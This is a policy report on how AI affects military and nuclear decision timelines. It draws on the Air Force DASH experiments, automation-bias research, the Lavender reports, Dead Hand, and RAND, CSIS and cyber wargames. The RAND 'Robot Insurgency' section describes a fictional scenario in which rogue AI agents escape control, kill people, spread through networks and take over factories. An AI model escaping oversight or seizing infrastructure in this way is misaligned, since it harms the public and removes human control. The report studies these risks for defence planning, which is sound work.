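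Military systems could get into a similar loop if one side's drones moved forward, the other side's defenses classified the move as an attack and fired, and the first side's software fired back. The result would be inadvertent escalation, a widening of the conflict that neither side intended. The analogy is weakest in how the crash ended, because one exchange could stop all the traders at once, and exchanges later canceled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. No one has that authority over two countries at war, and a missile strike can't be canceled. But a government can require a person's approval before any weapon fires, while trading firms let their programs trade all day without it. The analogy therefore applies best to systems that already act without approval, such as missile defenses in automatic mode.

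### How faster machines give time back

Automation can also give leaders more time to decide by speeding up detection and assessment on their own side. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) review this argument and the case against it in *Out of the Loop*. AI can process far more sensor data in a few minutes than people can, which might provide earlier warning and rule out some false alarms in seconds, before they reach the president.

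Past false alarms suggest where automation might save time. In June 1980, officers knew within minutes that the alarm was false but took half an hour to end the alert. A shared display of the sensor data and the verdict could have saved much of that time. In 1995, Norway's notice of its rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crews, and a program that matched launches with such notices might have given them an innocent explanation at once. Neither fix needs advanced AI. On Blair's schedule, assessment takes only three minutes, while reaching and briefing the president takes six, so speeding up the conference call could save more time than improving the sensors.

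Automation might help most by removing the deadline. The Federation of American Scientists' report mentions AI that reroutes messages through a communications network as conditions change. If orders could get through after an attack and enough weapons survived, the president could wait. That could extend the decision window from minutes to hours, which no improvement in radar processing could do.

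A fast assessment is useful only if it is right, and there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed countries, so software has had little to learn from. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selective information that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased output contributed to Soviet alarm over NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983. Getting VRYAN's answers sooner would have left Soviet leaders worse off. In a survey of 85 experts that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, a large majority thought technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation, though this measures opinion rather than what the systems do.

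Some delays are also worth keeping. One panelist at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that slowness can calm a crisis, because diplomats working through human channels move more cautiously. Software that speeds up those exchanges may remove time the other side would have used to reconsider.

### A saving that an opponent can cancel

In the timeline equation at the start of this report, the time to choose is whatever remains of the missile's flight after all the other steps, so faster assessment lengthens it and faster missiles shorten it. Suppose AI cuts the assessment on Blair's schedule from three minutes to one, and an opponent then fields faster missiles. Detection still takes one minute, the calls and briefing six, and execution ten. The radars still confirm the attack by minute 15 at the latest.

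| Case | Flight time (minutes) | Assessment (minutes) | Must choose by | Time to choose (minutes) | Time left after the latest radar confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blair's schedule | 27 | 3 | Minute 17 | 7 | 2 minutes |
| AI speeds up assessment | 27 | 1 | Minute 17 | 9 | 2 minutes |
| Missiles also arrive 2 minutes sooner | 25 | 1 | Minute 15 | 7 | None |
| Missiles arrive 5 minutes sooner | 22 | 1 | Minute 12 | 4 | None; the deadline comes first |

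In the third case, the president has the same seven minutes as on Blair's schedule, but they come earlier in the attack. Software can analyze a signal sooner, but the radar still can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so the president may have to choose just as the radar report arrives. The president would be deciding on weaker evidence, even though the window is the same length.

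Even if automation made assessment instant, it would save only three minutes, while a missile from a submarine near the coast already arrives about 12 minutes sooner than one from Russia. Automating the warning system can therefore offset only a small loss of flight time. Bigger savings would have to come from the conference call or the ten minutes of execution, some of which is spent checking that the order is genuine.

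### The Air Force times its planners

In 2025, the US Air Force began a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software companies had about two weeks to build AI tools for one step of battle planning, and military staff then worked through simulated problems with and without them. The tools are decision-support systems, which assess a situation or recommend actions but leave the decision to a person. Officials said the tools in the first sprint sped up planning sevenfold, with no more mistakes than people made. They have published more about the next three events. The last one combined several steps and was called MASH.

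| Experiment | Task | People without AI | AI tools | Reported quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Error rates similar to people's; one tool's plans about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan whole courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | People's plans 48% viable; best tool's 97% |
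| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, match weapons and plan | 1 tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 taskings in that time | Analysis still under way in the first reports |

Published figures for the speed-up in DASH 2 differ. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used the times in the table, which came from Major General Robert Claude, to calculate that the software was about 400 times faster per plan. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, called the speed-up "sixteen-fold", and one participant estimated that the unaided task took about ten minutes. The larger figure may cover only the software's running time, and the smaller one may also include the time a person takes to use the result. If so, the smaller figure is the relevant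 one for a commander waiting for a plan.

Accounts of the plans' quality also differ. The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), says the software was as accurate as people. It lists speed, quantity and quality as the measures but gives no rule for scoring quality. Claude was less enthusiastic and said some plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. A mistake like that is easy to miss because the plan looks sensible to anyone who doesn't think of the weather.

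Checking the software's plans could use up much of the time it saves. If an officer needed two minutes to check each plan, ten plans would take 20 minutes, longer than the people in DASH 2 took to write three of their own. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. That is too many for people to check, so the software ranks the plans and people look at the top few. A commander then depends on the ranking much as a president depends on whoever shortens the book of strikes.

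The results of DASH 3 look much better. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account, that people took about 19 minutes and that evaluators considered 48 percent of their plans "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97 percent for the best AI tool. Henley doesn't describe how the evaluators applied that standard. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and the typical human result, and the best team of officers might have scored well above 48 percent.

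Ohlund gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately stressed the participants and gave them problems from outside their training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which the people, unlike the software, tended to forget under pressure. The company with the best tool had also reworked the spreadsheets and text so its software could use them. The experiment covered one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan, and Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

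The officers' low score of 48 percent could reflect the unfamiliar task as much as the time limit, because the Air Force did not compare them with officers who had more time or worked on familiar problems. DASH 3 does show that good software can outperform unprepared people at a defined planning task in a short time.

In the MASH result, the team used the time it saved to make more plans rather than to think longer about each one. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia said that his team needed up to an hour for one tasking without the tool and could finish five or six in that time with it. A military that uses AI this way gives its opponent more attacks to deal with and its own commanders more decisions per hour.

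A sprint in July 2026 put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the tools can free up attention but gives no times or error rates. In the same article, Ohlund said the experiments were moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would be closer to a leader's problem than those in the earlier sprints. Staff planners look for good ways to hit a target that someone else has chosen. A president has to decide whether to attack at all, perhaps without knowing whether the warning is real, and no evaluator could give that choice a validity score such as 97 percent. DASH provides good evidence that AI can get options to a leader sooner, but none that the leader would choose better from them.

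### When approval takes seconds

Keeping a person in charge protects against a machine's mistakes only if the person can catch them. People often miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, as a Patriot missile crew did in 2003.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Participants flew a simple simulated aircraft and watched its gauges. Some had a computer aid that pointed out problems, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. When the aid missed a problem, people who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for people without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, people followed it about 65 percent of the time.

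These participants were students, but experience may not help much. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka, Heers and colleagues gave airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire that their other instruments did not support. The pilots shut the engine down, and most later remembered seeing supporting signs that had not been there. Their false memories resemble the petty officer's mistaken reports on the Vincennes. Both experiments show that people defer to machines, but neither compared short deadlines with long ones to measure how much more people defer in a hurry.

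Some people trust AI too little. The War Zone describes a pilot in a military test who switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced that it would endanger him. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security context. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. Brief training could therefore lead officers to trust a tool too much if it makes them comfortable with the tool but doesn't teach them how it fails. In DASH 3, one lieutenant's trust grew as she found that some outputs were "about 80% solutions", which was reasonable if she kept checking for what was wrong or missing.

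When software is right more often than people are, deferring to it may reduce the total number of errors, even though people miss some they would once have caught. This argument is much weaker for nuclear warning, where every alarm about an attack so far has been false and a single accepted error could kill millions. Operators who have seen a system handle thousands of harmless signals correctly could come to trust it, and so be less likely to question a false warning of an attack.

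A heavy workload can reduce human review to a quick approval even when nobody is under attack. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, and officers said the check was mainly to make sure the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its software only helps analysts, who must examine each target independently.

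At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At five minutes each, it would take more than 3,000 hours. If the officers' account is right, the time was short because of a demand for many targets and a system that could supply them faster than people could examine them, not because of an incoming missile. By their account, many of the targets were at home, so the army could have waited. An officer who finds nothing wrong with the first 50 names also has less reason to expect a problem with the next one.

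At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics also warned that AI may select military targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The deadline in such cases is partly a policy choice, because a commander can set a minimum time per target or limit how many targets one officer may approve in an hour. A president facing a missile attack does not have these options.

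### Handing over the launch decision

A government worried about short warning times could also decide before the crisis and let a machine carry out the decision. This is a form of pre-delegation, which means giving subordinates or machines advance authority to use force under stated conditions. The Soviet Union built a partly automated version called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found such signs and had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

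In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response system of its own, because faster and stealthier weapons could destroy its command system before a president could act. A Dead Hand could lengthen the decision window, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But this works only if the system waits for actual explosions. A system that launched on warning alone would leave nobody time to decide, and a fault like the ones in 1979 and 1980 could start a war.

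A government could also be tempted to automate nuclear launches for a less defensive reason, to make its threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer would carry it out regardless of the consequences. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments to test whether automated threats are more convincing. The participants were 800 British adults in 2023, about 1,060 in early 2024, and 117 members of the British Parliament later that year.

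Everyone read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. At first, the warning did not mention nuclear weapons. In two later versions, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses them. In one version he would order the launch himself, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public saw one of these two versions, and members of Parliament saw both in random order.

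In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear launch by 12.3 percentage points compared with the same threat under Putin's control. It also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by over 13 points. The share of people strongly opposed to crossing the line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. For the second experiment, the researchers removed a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

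The members of Parliament reacted differently. They put the chance of a nuclear launch at about 39 percent whether or not the threat was automated, and saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident, but they were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters. The result is harder to trust because support fell without a matching change in the perceived risk, especially with only 117 participants.

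None of the participants faced a deadline, so the experiments don't measure how well people decide in minutes. They suggest that a government might deliberately use automation to remove its own leader's decision window, because giving up the chance to reconsider makes a threat more frightening. The incentive looks modest if the audience for the threat is elected politicians. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such systems incredibly dangerous and do not recommend them.

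### What the rules require

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement, with no way to check whether either side complies. Schwartz and Horowitz list France and the United Kingdom as having made similar commitments, but do not list Russia.

A month after the Lima meeting, the US defense act for 2025 put a related principle into law. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to the two presidents' agreement. Section 1638 states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete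 Accomplishment*. AGORA, a policy database, lists the section under the title "Sense of Congress", which means it is a statement of opinion or policy rather than a prohibition with penalties. The section's wording protects the steps after the president has chosen. An AI system that assessed the warning, drafted the options and recommended one could satisfy it as long as people carried out the order.

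In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter text for the 2027 act. It would ban AI and autonomous systems from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require that people be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, that these weapons record how they select targets, and that the military collect reports of failures and near misses. Such records would make it possible to measure how long operators actually spend on each approval. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. In early December 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act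 for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill.

For other autonomous weapons, a Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has never had a clear definition. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds might meet that standard or fall far short of it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that countries need to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. For nuclear weapons, these could include showing the president the raw sensor reports next to the software's conclusion, or having a separate team look for reasons to think the alarm is false. Both would take up some of the minutes automation saved.

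## RAND's games on autonomous forces and a rogue AI

Requiring people to approve each shot doesn't slow a weapon whose owner has already allowed it to fire by itself. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which both sides relied heavily on AI and autonomous weapons. In the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), lead author Yuna Wong said the team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate just as fast.

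### A conflict around the Senkaku Islands

The game was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous forces. China let machines make many battlefield decisions, though people still crewed much of its fleet. The United States and Japan left most decisions to people but relied more on uncrewed forces.

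The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The carrier was so old-fashioned that this made little difference.
2. American and Japanese warships held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their missile defenses to work without human approval. China only watched.
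3. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations, used AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. They then sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, which caused the first deaths.
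6. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the islands. Despite their defenses, the fleets suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

The game ended there, although the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

### How much of the escalation came from speed

RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation" in the game. Wong said the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage.

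The sequence of moves supports the claim about expectations better than the claim about speed. A blockade and a submarine campaign would normally last days or weeks, and the Sasakawa account does not attribute any particular move to machine speed. Speed probably mattered most when China shot down the aircraft and when the fleets defended themselves against missiles. But the United States and Japan sank the crewed submarine only after deciding that China's behavior had become unacceptable, which sounds like a deliberate human choice.

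Misunderstanding explains more of the escalation. The Americans could not tell what a one-ship blockade was meant to achieve. China may have thought there was little risk in attacking a cargo ship and aircraft with nobody aboard, but those attacks led its opponents to kill a submarine crew. Before the game, Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. Wong said the first human deaths in the game "really raised the temperature".

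### What the players chose

According to RAND, players tried to signal resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were. Putting ships' missile defenses on automatic during an exercise signals to an opponent that the ships will respond to an attack without an officer's approval. China did not react, which could mean that the signal worked, that nobody noticed it, or that China never intended to attack the exercise.

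Players could order a cyberattack on a carrier, but the rules or the umpires had to settle how much damage it did and how many missiles got through a fleet's defenses. Laoshi was fictional, so its orders also had to come from a player, an umpire or a rule. If the designers assumed that machines act before people can step in, then the finding of escalation at machine speed partly reflects that assumption. The players' bewilderment at the blockade and their reaction to the first deaths are better evidence, because they show how people responded to what the machines did.

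RAND also inferred from the contrast between the two sides that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can stop to think and the loss of a machine gives less reason to retaliate. The most dangerous combination is the reverse, in which machines make the decisions and people do the fighting. But China was also the side trying to change the status quo, so one game can't show whether its reliance on AI or its aims caused the escalation.

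Uncrewed forces could also make a crisis worse, because an opponent may be more willing to attack them. In an invented example, a rival has a 10 percent chance of attacking a crewed ship, and an attack has an 80 percent chance of provoking retaliation, so the overall chance of retaliation is 8 percent. If the ship is uncrewed, the chance of an attack might be 40 percent and the chance that it provokes retaliation only 30 percent, so the overall chance rises to 12 percent. RAND's finding that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones fits this pattern.

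### Nobody left to hurry

The crew of a ship whose defenses are on automatic may have nothing left to decide once a missile appears, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute. The players made their decision when they chose the setting, before any missile was on its way. If they chose badly, it was because they failed to foresee what the machines might do. Ten more minutes during an attack would help only if someone could still intervene.

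People did make decisions about the blockade, but they had trouble understanding it. Extra time would not have helped much unless China could explain what its AI was doing, and according to the Sasakawa account, people may not understand even their own machines. The game is therefore weak evidence about how well people think in a hurry, but it does show how a government could give up its decision window before a crisis becomes urgent.

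Keeping people in charge also put the United States and Japan at a disadvantage. RAND concluded that their more cautious approach left them reacting to China, which could choose when to escalate. A commander who is losing the initiative has a reason to hand more decisions to machines, even if both sides would be safer if people decided.

RAND calls the report "exploratory" and recommends games with more scenarios. The study covered only conventional conflicts, so the game did not test nuclear decisions. Wong values games mainly for raising questions that planners have missed, and she quoted Thomas Schelling's remark that even intelligent people cannot list what has not occurred to them. A single game can raise such questions without showing how often a crisis would turn out the same way.

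Laird (2020), a contributor to the report, made a stronger argument in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, that fear of a sudden attack by autonomous weapons would leave leaders less time for strategic decisions and tempt them to strike first. He also warned that a machine programmed to exploit every opening might treat an enemy's pause as a chance to attack. He was reasoning about a future confrontation between the United States and Russia, not reporting what players had done. The game did not test the second danger because it ended soon after the American and Japanese fleets withdrew.

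If the important choices come before a crisis, agreements about them have to come before it too. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a later tabletop exercise in which Shugart, a retired submarine commander, and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution gave the United States and China large uncrewed forces in the South China Sea. Shugart had worked out possible confidence-building measures, from an American statement on new norms to extensive negotiations with China.

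### Twenty-six deaths and no known attacker

In another RAND exercise, people kept control of the decision but did not know who had attacked them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, a group of senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

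In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country. Similar attacks were reported worldwide. The participants had to recommend a response without knowing who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

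Each session lasted two hours, so the group had about an hour per turn, including the briefings. RAND kept the exercise short so that it could run many sessions with people who had not prepared. Nobody faced a countdown of minutes, and RAND gave every group the same amount of time.

The 50 participants were seven current or former top officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in one group had government experience, while another group had 11 analysts and one government staff member. All four groups treated who had carried out the attack as a central question, so the concern was not limited to either officials or analysts.

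### Why the first choice was hard to reverse

The participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favored | Relationship with China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to block Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member of the coalition |
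| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Essential partner |

Participants considered many of these responses mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilize against China around Taiwan while asking for its close cooperation against a rogue AI. If it mobilized in the first week and discovered in the second that the attacker was an AI, it would need help from a country it had just threatened. It could recall its ships, but China might not trust the United States or might already have mobilized in response.

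Let p be the probability that China was responsible, W the harm from waiting a week if it was, and M the harm from mobilizing against it if it was not. Waiting is better if (1 − p)M is greater than pW. If p is 60 percent, that means waiting is better when a mistaken mobilization would do more than one and a half times as much harm as a delay. So even a government that thinks China is probably guilty may do better to wait. M includes the loss of China's cooperation, which is especially harmful if the real attacker is an AI spreading through networks in both countries.

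The participants also worried that more attacks might follow, and said this uncertainty would push them toward more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Waiting was dangerous for them, as it is for a president when missiles are heading for the silos, although the participants didn't know when the next attack would come or whether there would be one.

Participants suggested some steps that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Like starting the bombers' engines in 1980, these steps offer some protection before the government has decided what is happening. But participants did not know which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut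 them down selectively, or how much a shutdown would harm the economy.

### What the exercise can show about uncertainty

RAND withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and invited participants to discuss it, so their interest in the question is not surprising. Their finding that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible is more informative, because a leader could not pursue all of them while waiting for evidence. However, the participants considered courses of action that their fictional staffs presented, and different options might have been easier to combine.

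RAND analysts identified the main issues from notes of the discussions and did not score the quality of each group's decisions. The exercise can therefore show what people wanted to know, but not whether an extra hour would have improved their recommendations. An extra hour without new evidence would have left them with the same suspects, while a week that revealed the attacker, as in the scenario, could have changed the right answer.

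The two RAND games differ most in whether people controlled the decisions. In the 2020 game, some decisions happened too fast for people to make them, and requiring human approval could have restored their control. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, people already had the decision but needed better information, which automation might provide. Participants wanted a way to analyze AI agents quickly and trace their origin, perhaps with help from AI companies. But one group pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications, so officials might need a separate network to share the findings or even to meet.

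Smith and colleagues suggest future runs in which participants might be able to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing those groups with groups that lack this ability would come closer to an experimental wargame. The four completed runs could not serve as a strict comparison group because RAND made small changes to the scenario and the options as it went along.

RAND has since used the same format on a larger scale. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members in an AI-enabled cybersecurity crisis.

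Even ten runs would reveal only large effects. Suppose five groups could identify the attacker quickly and five could not, and one of the first five recommended mobilizing against China, compared with four of the other five. If faster identification made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 10 percent of the time.

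## Controlled games on AI and cyber threats to nuclear command

RAND put every group in the Robot Insurgency exercise through almost the same crisis, so nobody could tell how much any one feature mattered. Two other research teams randomly assigned players to groups and changed one or two features between the groups. They changed uncertainty about a rival's AI and the danger that a cyberattack could cut a government off from its own nuclear weapons, both of which many people expect to make leaders rush. Neither team changed the time available.

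### A rival whose AI is unknown

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two games in early 2023, which it describes in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players all had at least ten years of national security experience. They made decisions for Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of real ones.

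CSIS randomly assigned players to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same information about the crisis, the military balance and Green State's goals, but different intelligence estimates of Purple State's AI. One group learned how extensively Purple State used AI compared with Green State. The other knew that Purple State had AI but not how its leaders and armed forces relied on it.

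In the first round, each player picked three responses to the dispute from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures in six grades of severity. In the second, Purple State fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing four Green State advisers. In the third, it struck Green State's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. CSIS had scripted all of Purple State's moves, so nothing the players did could make it de-escalate.

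In the last two rounds, players chose a military response and which part of Purple State's military network to attack: its sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons. They also rated the nuclear risk of their response from 1 (no risk) to 6 (a large nuclear attack on civilian targets).

CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in the kinds of measures they chose in the first round, how severe those measures were, what they attacked later or how they rated the nuclear risk. The one significant difference came in the third round, when players who knew about Purple State's AI preferred limited strikes, while those who did not know chose stronger conventional attacks and argued for "escalating to de-escalate", which means hitting hard enough to persuade the other side to stop.

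The experienced players in both groups saw machine speed as a danger and tried to slow the crisis down. They wanted to talk directly to Purple State's leaders in case its software misread what Green State was doing. Some who knew about the AI suggested attacking or confusing Purple State's decision-making systems, to give people time to respond before machines retaliated. In the other group, some worried that cutting Purple State's communications would leave its AI giving advice based on old information. But an attack meant to slow a rival's machines could convince its leaders that they were about to lose control of their weapons, and CSIS warned that blinding a rival might set off a dead hand.

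### What 29 players can rule out

CSIS treats the lack of a difference between the groups as evidence that AI does not make crises inherently more dangerous. But both groups faced a rival with AI, so the comparison can only show the effect of knowing about a rival's AI. Measuring the effect of the AI itself would require a group whose rival had none. CSIS lists that version among those it would like to run.

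The sample is also too small to rule out anything but a very large effect. If half the players in each group had chosen an aggressive response, a true difference of up to about 36 percentage points in either direction would still be consistent with that result, because the groups had only 14 and 15 players. CSIS can therefore rule out that ignorance of a rival's AI turns nearly everyone from cautious to aggressive, but not that it makes a leader 20 percentage points more likely to order a major attack, which would matter greatly in a real crisis. Players in the same room also heard one another's arguments, so their choices provide less independent information than 29 separate interviews would.

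The two groups' first-round responses were about the same on average, but they were distributed differently across the six grades. Players who knew about Purple State's AI chose the mildest grade 10 times, compared with 4 times in the other group. Players who did not know chose the third grade 23 times (60 percent of their choices), compared with 14 times (36 percent) for those who knew. CSIS suggests that the players who did not know were using firmer moves to test what Purple State could do. The stronger attacks in the third round fit that explanation, but chance could also produce a gap at one or two grades.

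The statistically significant result in the third round needs similar caution because CSIS reports six main comparisons. If these were independent and none reflected a real difference, there would still be about a 26 percent chance of at least one passing the usual test of significance. The games give reason to suspect that leaders strike harder when they don't understand a rival's AI, and a larger study could test this.

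CSIS did not vary how long players had to decide. The players also didn't use AI themselves, so the games can't show whether it would have helped them decide faster or better.

### A cyber weapon and a vulnerability

A much larger series of games, the International Crisis Wargame, dealt with cyberattacks on nuclear command. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) analyzed the decisions of 580 players in 115 teams. The series began in 2018, and the Hoover Institution counts more than 600 players by the end of data collection. They ranged from students to a former head of state. Just over half had at least 15 years of professional experience, 27 percent had worked in government, and 16 percent called themselves nuclear experts.

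Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State, which had the same military and economic strength as its neighbor, Other State. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and seized the region. In the second, it invaded Our State, prepared its nuclear forces and considered using them first. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan and chose from 16 possible actions, and then each player filled out a survey. The two scenarios together took about three hours.

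No opponent responded to the teams' plans, and what a team did in the first scenario did not affect the second, so the game was closer to an experiment on small committees than to an ordinary wargame. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) explains that the designers accepted this loss of realism so they could compare many teams under the same conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. The first group had a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons, but the teams didn't know how long the effect would last or how long they would keep their access to Other State's systems. The second group had an intelligence report that Other State had such a weapon against them, and no clear way to fix the vulnerability. The third group had both the weapon and the vulnerability, and the fourth had neither. The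 researchers made the weapon far more powerful than a real one would probably be, because if even this weapon made no difference, a weaker one would be unlikely to matter.

This design helps separate the pressures that a short decision window creates. Vulnerable teams had as much time to think as the others, but they might lose the ability to use their nuclear weapons if they waited. Their choices therefore show how people respond to a penalty for waiting when they are not short of time.

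### Which teams used nuclear weapons

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and about 9 percent did so in the second.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | Planned a cyberattack on the rival's nuclear command, second scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | 92% |
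| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | Just over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | As above |

Every team that used nuclear weapons had the cyber weapon. The percentages imply only about nine such teams, but the pattern is unlikely to be chance. If half the teams had the cyber weapon and it made no difference, the chance that all nine would have it is about 1 in 500. The other differences are less certain. The gap between 21 and 11 percent is about three teams, and the differences in first-scenario alerts could easily be chance.

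Nuclear alerts became much more common in the second scenario, in which 81 percent of all teams raised their alert level. The share was almost 90 percent among teams with a cyber weapon and lowest among teams with only a vulnerability. Fear of losing control did not push the vulnerable teams to get their forces ready first.

The cyber weapon seems to have encouraged teams to try to disarm Other State. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them. Of these, 39 planned a cyberattack on nuclear command, and 19 of those combined it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. Many players also considered a cyberattack less escalatory, partly because it might stay secret.

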